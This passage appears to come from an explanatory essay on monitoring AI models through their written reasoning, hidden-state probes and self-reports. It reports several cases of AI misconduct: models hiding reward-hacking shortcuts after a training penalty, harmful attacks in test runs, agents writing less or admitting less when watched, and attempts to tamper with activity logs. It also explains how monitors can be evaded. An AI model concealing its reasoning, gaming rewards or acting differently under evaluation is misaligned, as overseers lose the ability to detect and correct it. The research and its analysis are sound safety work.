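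When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it recognized that its target was a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. In another test, Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model then quit every time within four turns of losing its target. Permission to quit prevented the attacks more reliably than recognizing a real company did. A system's sense that something is wrong is more useful when the system can act on it, as with the monkeys that could opt out of a trial.

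### Training against a monitoring signal

Developers who can see misconduct in a model's reasoning may be tempted to penalize it there, but this can give the model a reason to hide it. Suppose that an honest attempt at a task earns an average reward of 0.1 and a shortcut earns 0.5. If developers subtract 0.45 whenever the model mentions the shortcut, taking it openly earns 0.05, less than an honest attempt, while taking it silently still earns 0.5. Without the penalty, the shortcut would earn 0.5 whether or not the model mentioned it.

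Google found evidence of this effect in a small training run, not part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

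If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them would have roughly quadrupled. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model's behavior got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the model to leave them out.

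The same danger applies to readings of hidden states. If developers trained a model to lower a probe's score for deception, the model could become less deceptive or start representing deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. The score would look the same in both cases. Developers can also weaken a signal without training on it directly, for example by repeatedly keeping the versions of a model whose reasoning looks cleanest.

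Rewarding a monitor for reassuring readings, whether or not they are true, is harmful. Rewarding it for accuracy doesn't create an incentive to reassure, provided the people or software grading it can tell when it is wrong. That is why confession training scores the report separately from the conduct it describes.

### Visible reasoning as a weaker guide

Written reasoning has been the most convenient of the four signals because anyone can read it. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They described this method as imperfect and to be used alongside others, and warned that developers' decisions could weaken it.

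In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported encouraging evidence that models had little ability to control what they wrote while reasoning. But Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more of this control than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet.

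By September, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist was among the researchers who asked developers, in the 2025 paper, to report such changes.

In November, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they control their reasoning when they do write it. The first ability improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

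perplexity = exp(−average log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second ability. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

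The link with perplexity is awkward for developers because the first stage of training aims to lower perplexity. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of the link and asks all leading laboratories to publish their own figures. The post also cites a news report that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. Dehaene and Naccache identified the lack of such loops as a difference between language models and the brain. Loops might let a model act on a sign of error before writing anything, which could improve self-correction but leave overseers less text to read.

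AISI found similar trends in models it tested before release, as the Chinese news site ifeng reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for the models tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in normal use.

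Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected. According to ifeng, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to plan, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

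Losing access to a model's reasoning matters most when its actions look ordinary. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. If more of a model's thinking happens only in its hidden states, overseers will depend more on probes and similar tools, which are harder to interpret than written reasoning.

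### Use in release decisions

Laboratories already include some of these signals in their safety assessments. Wang and colleagues describe monitorability as a core part of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google published the results of its accidental penalty in the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic read the J-space of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model and found signs of deception during tests.

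These assessments can still miss serious problems. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not warn it of misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's. It had tested for biased reasoning and recklessness, and had reported milder cases, but never in an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Good tools for reading a model's states help little if no test puts the model in the relevant state.

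Anthropic has since added such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. It was simulated, so overseers can't tell from that statement, or even from an accurate reading of the belief behind it, what the models would do on a real network.

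Models often consider whether they are being tested, and they may then behave differently from how they would in normal use. ifeng reports that in 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Evaluators who can read a model's reasoning can see when its behavior may differ, but not what the difference would be.

### A layer of oversight or an aid to concealment

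Supporters of self-monitoring think it provides oversight that people can't easily replace. Human reviewers can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts, and an outside monitor may not reveal why an agent took an ordinary-looking step. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI systems. On this view, developers should preserve readable reasoning and train models to report on themselves, even if both sources of evidence are imperfect.

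A system that can tell what its behavior reveals could also use this knowledge to reveal less. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, and Mythos 5 admitted less when it expected its operators to read the answer. Both changes left the overseer with less information, though neither result proves an intention to conceal, since a model may simply write differently for different readers.

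So far, some of the worst conduct has remained visible. OpenAI reported that Astra agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning about it was still readable. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

On both views, better self-monitoring gives a system more information about itself. They differ on whether training will lead the system to share that information when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Developers could measure this by asking a model the same questions about its conduct with and without telling it that an overseer will read the answers. If later models detect more of their own errors but the gap between the two sets of answers widens, the added information is not reaching overseers.
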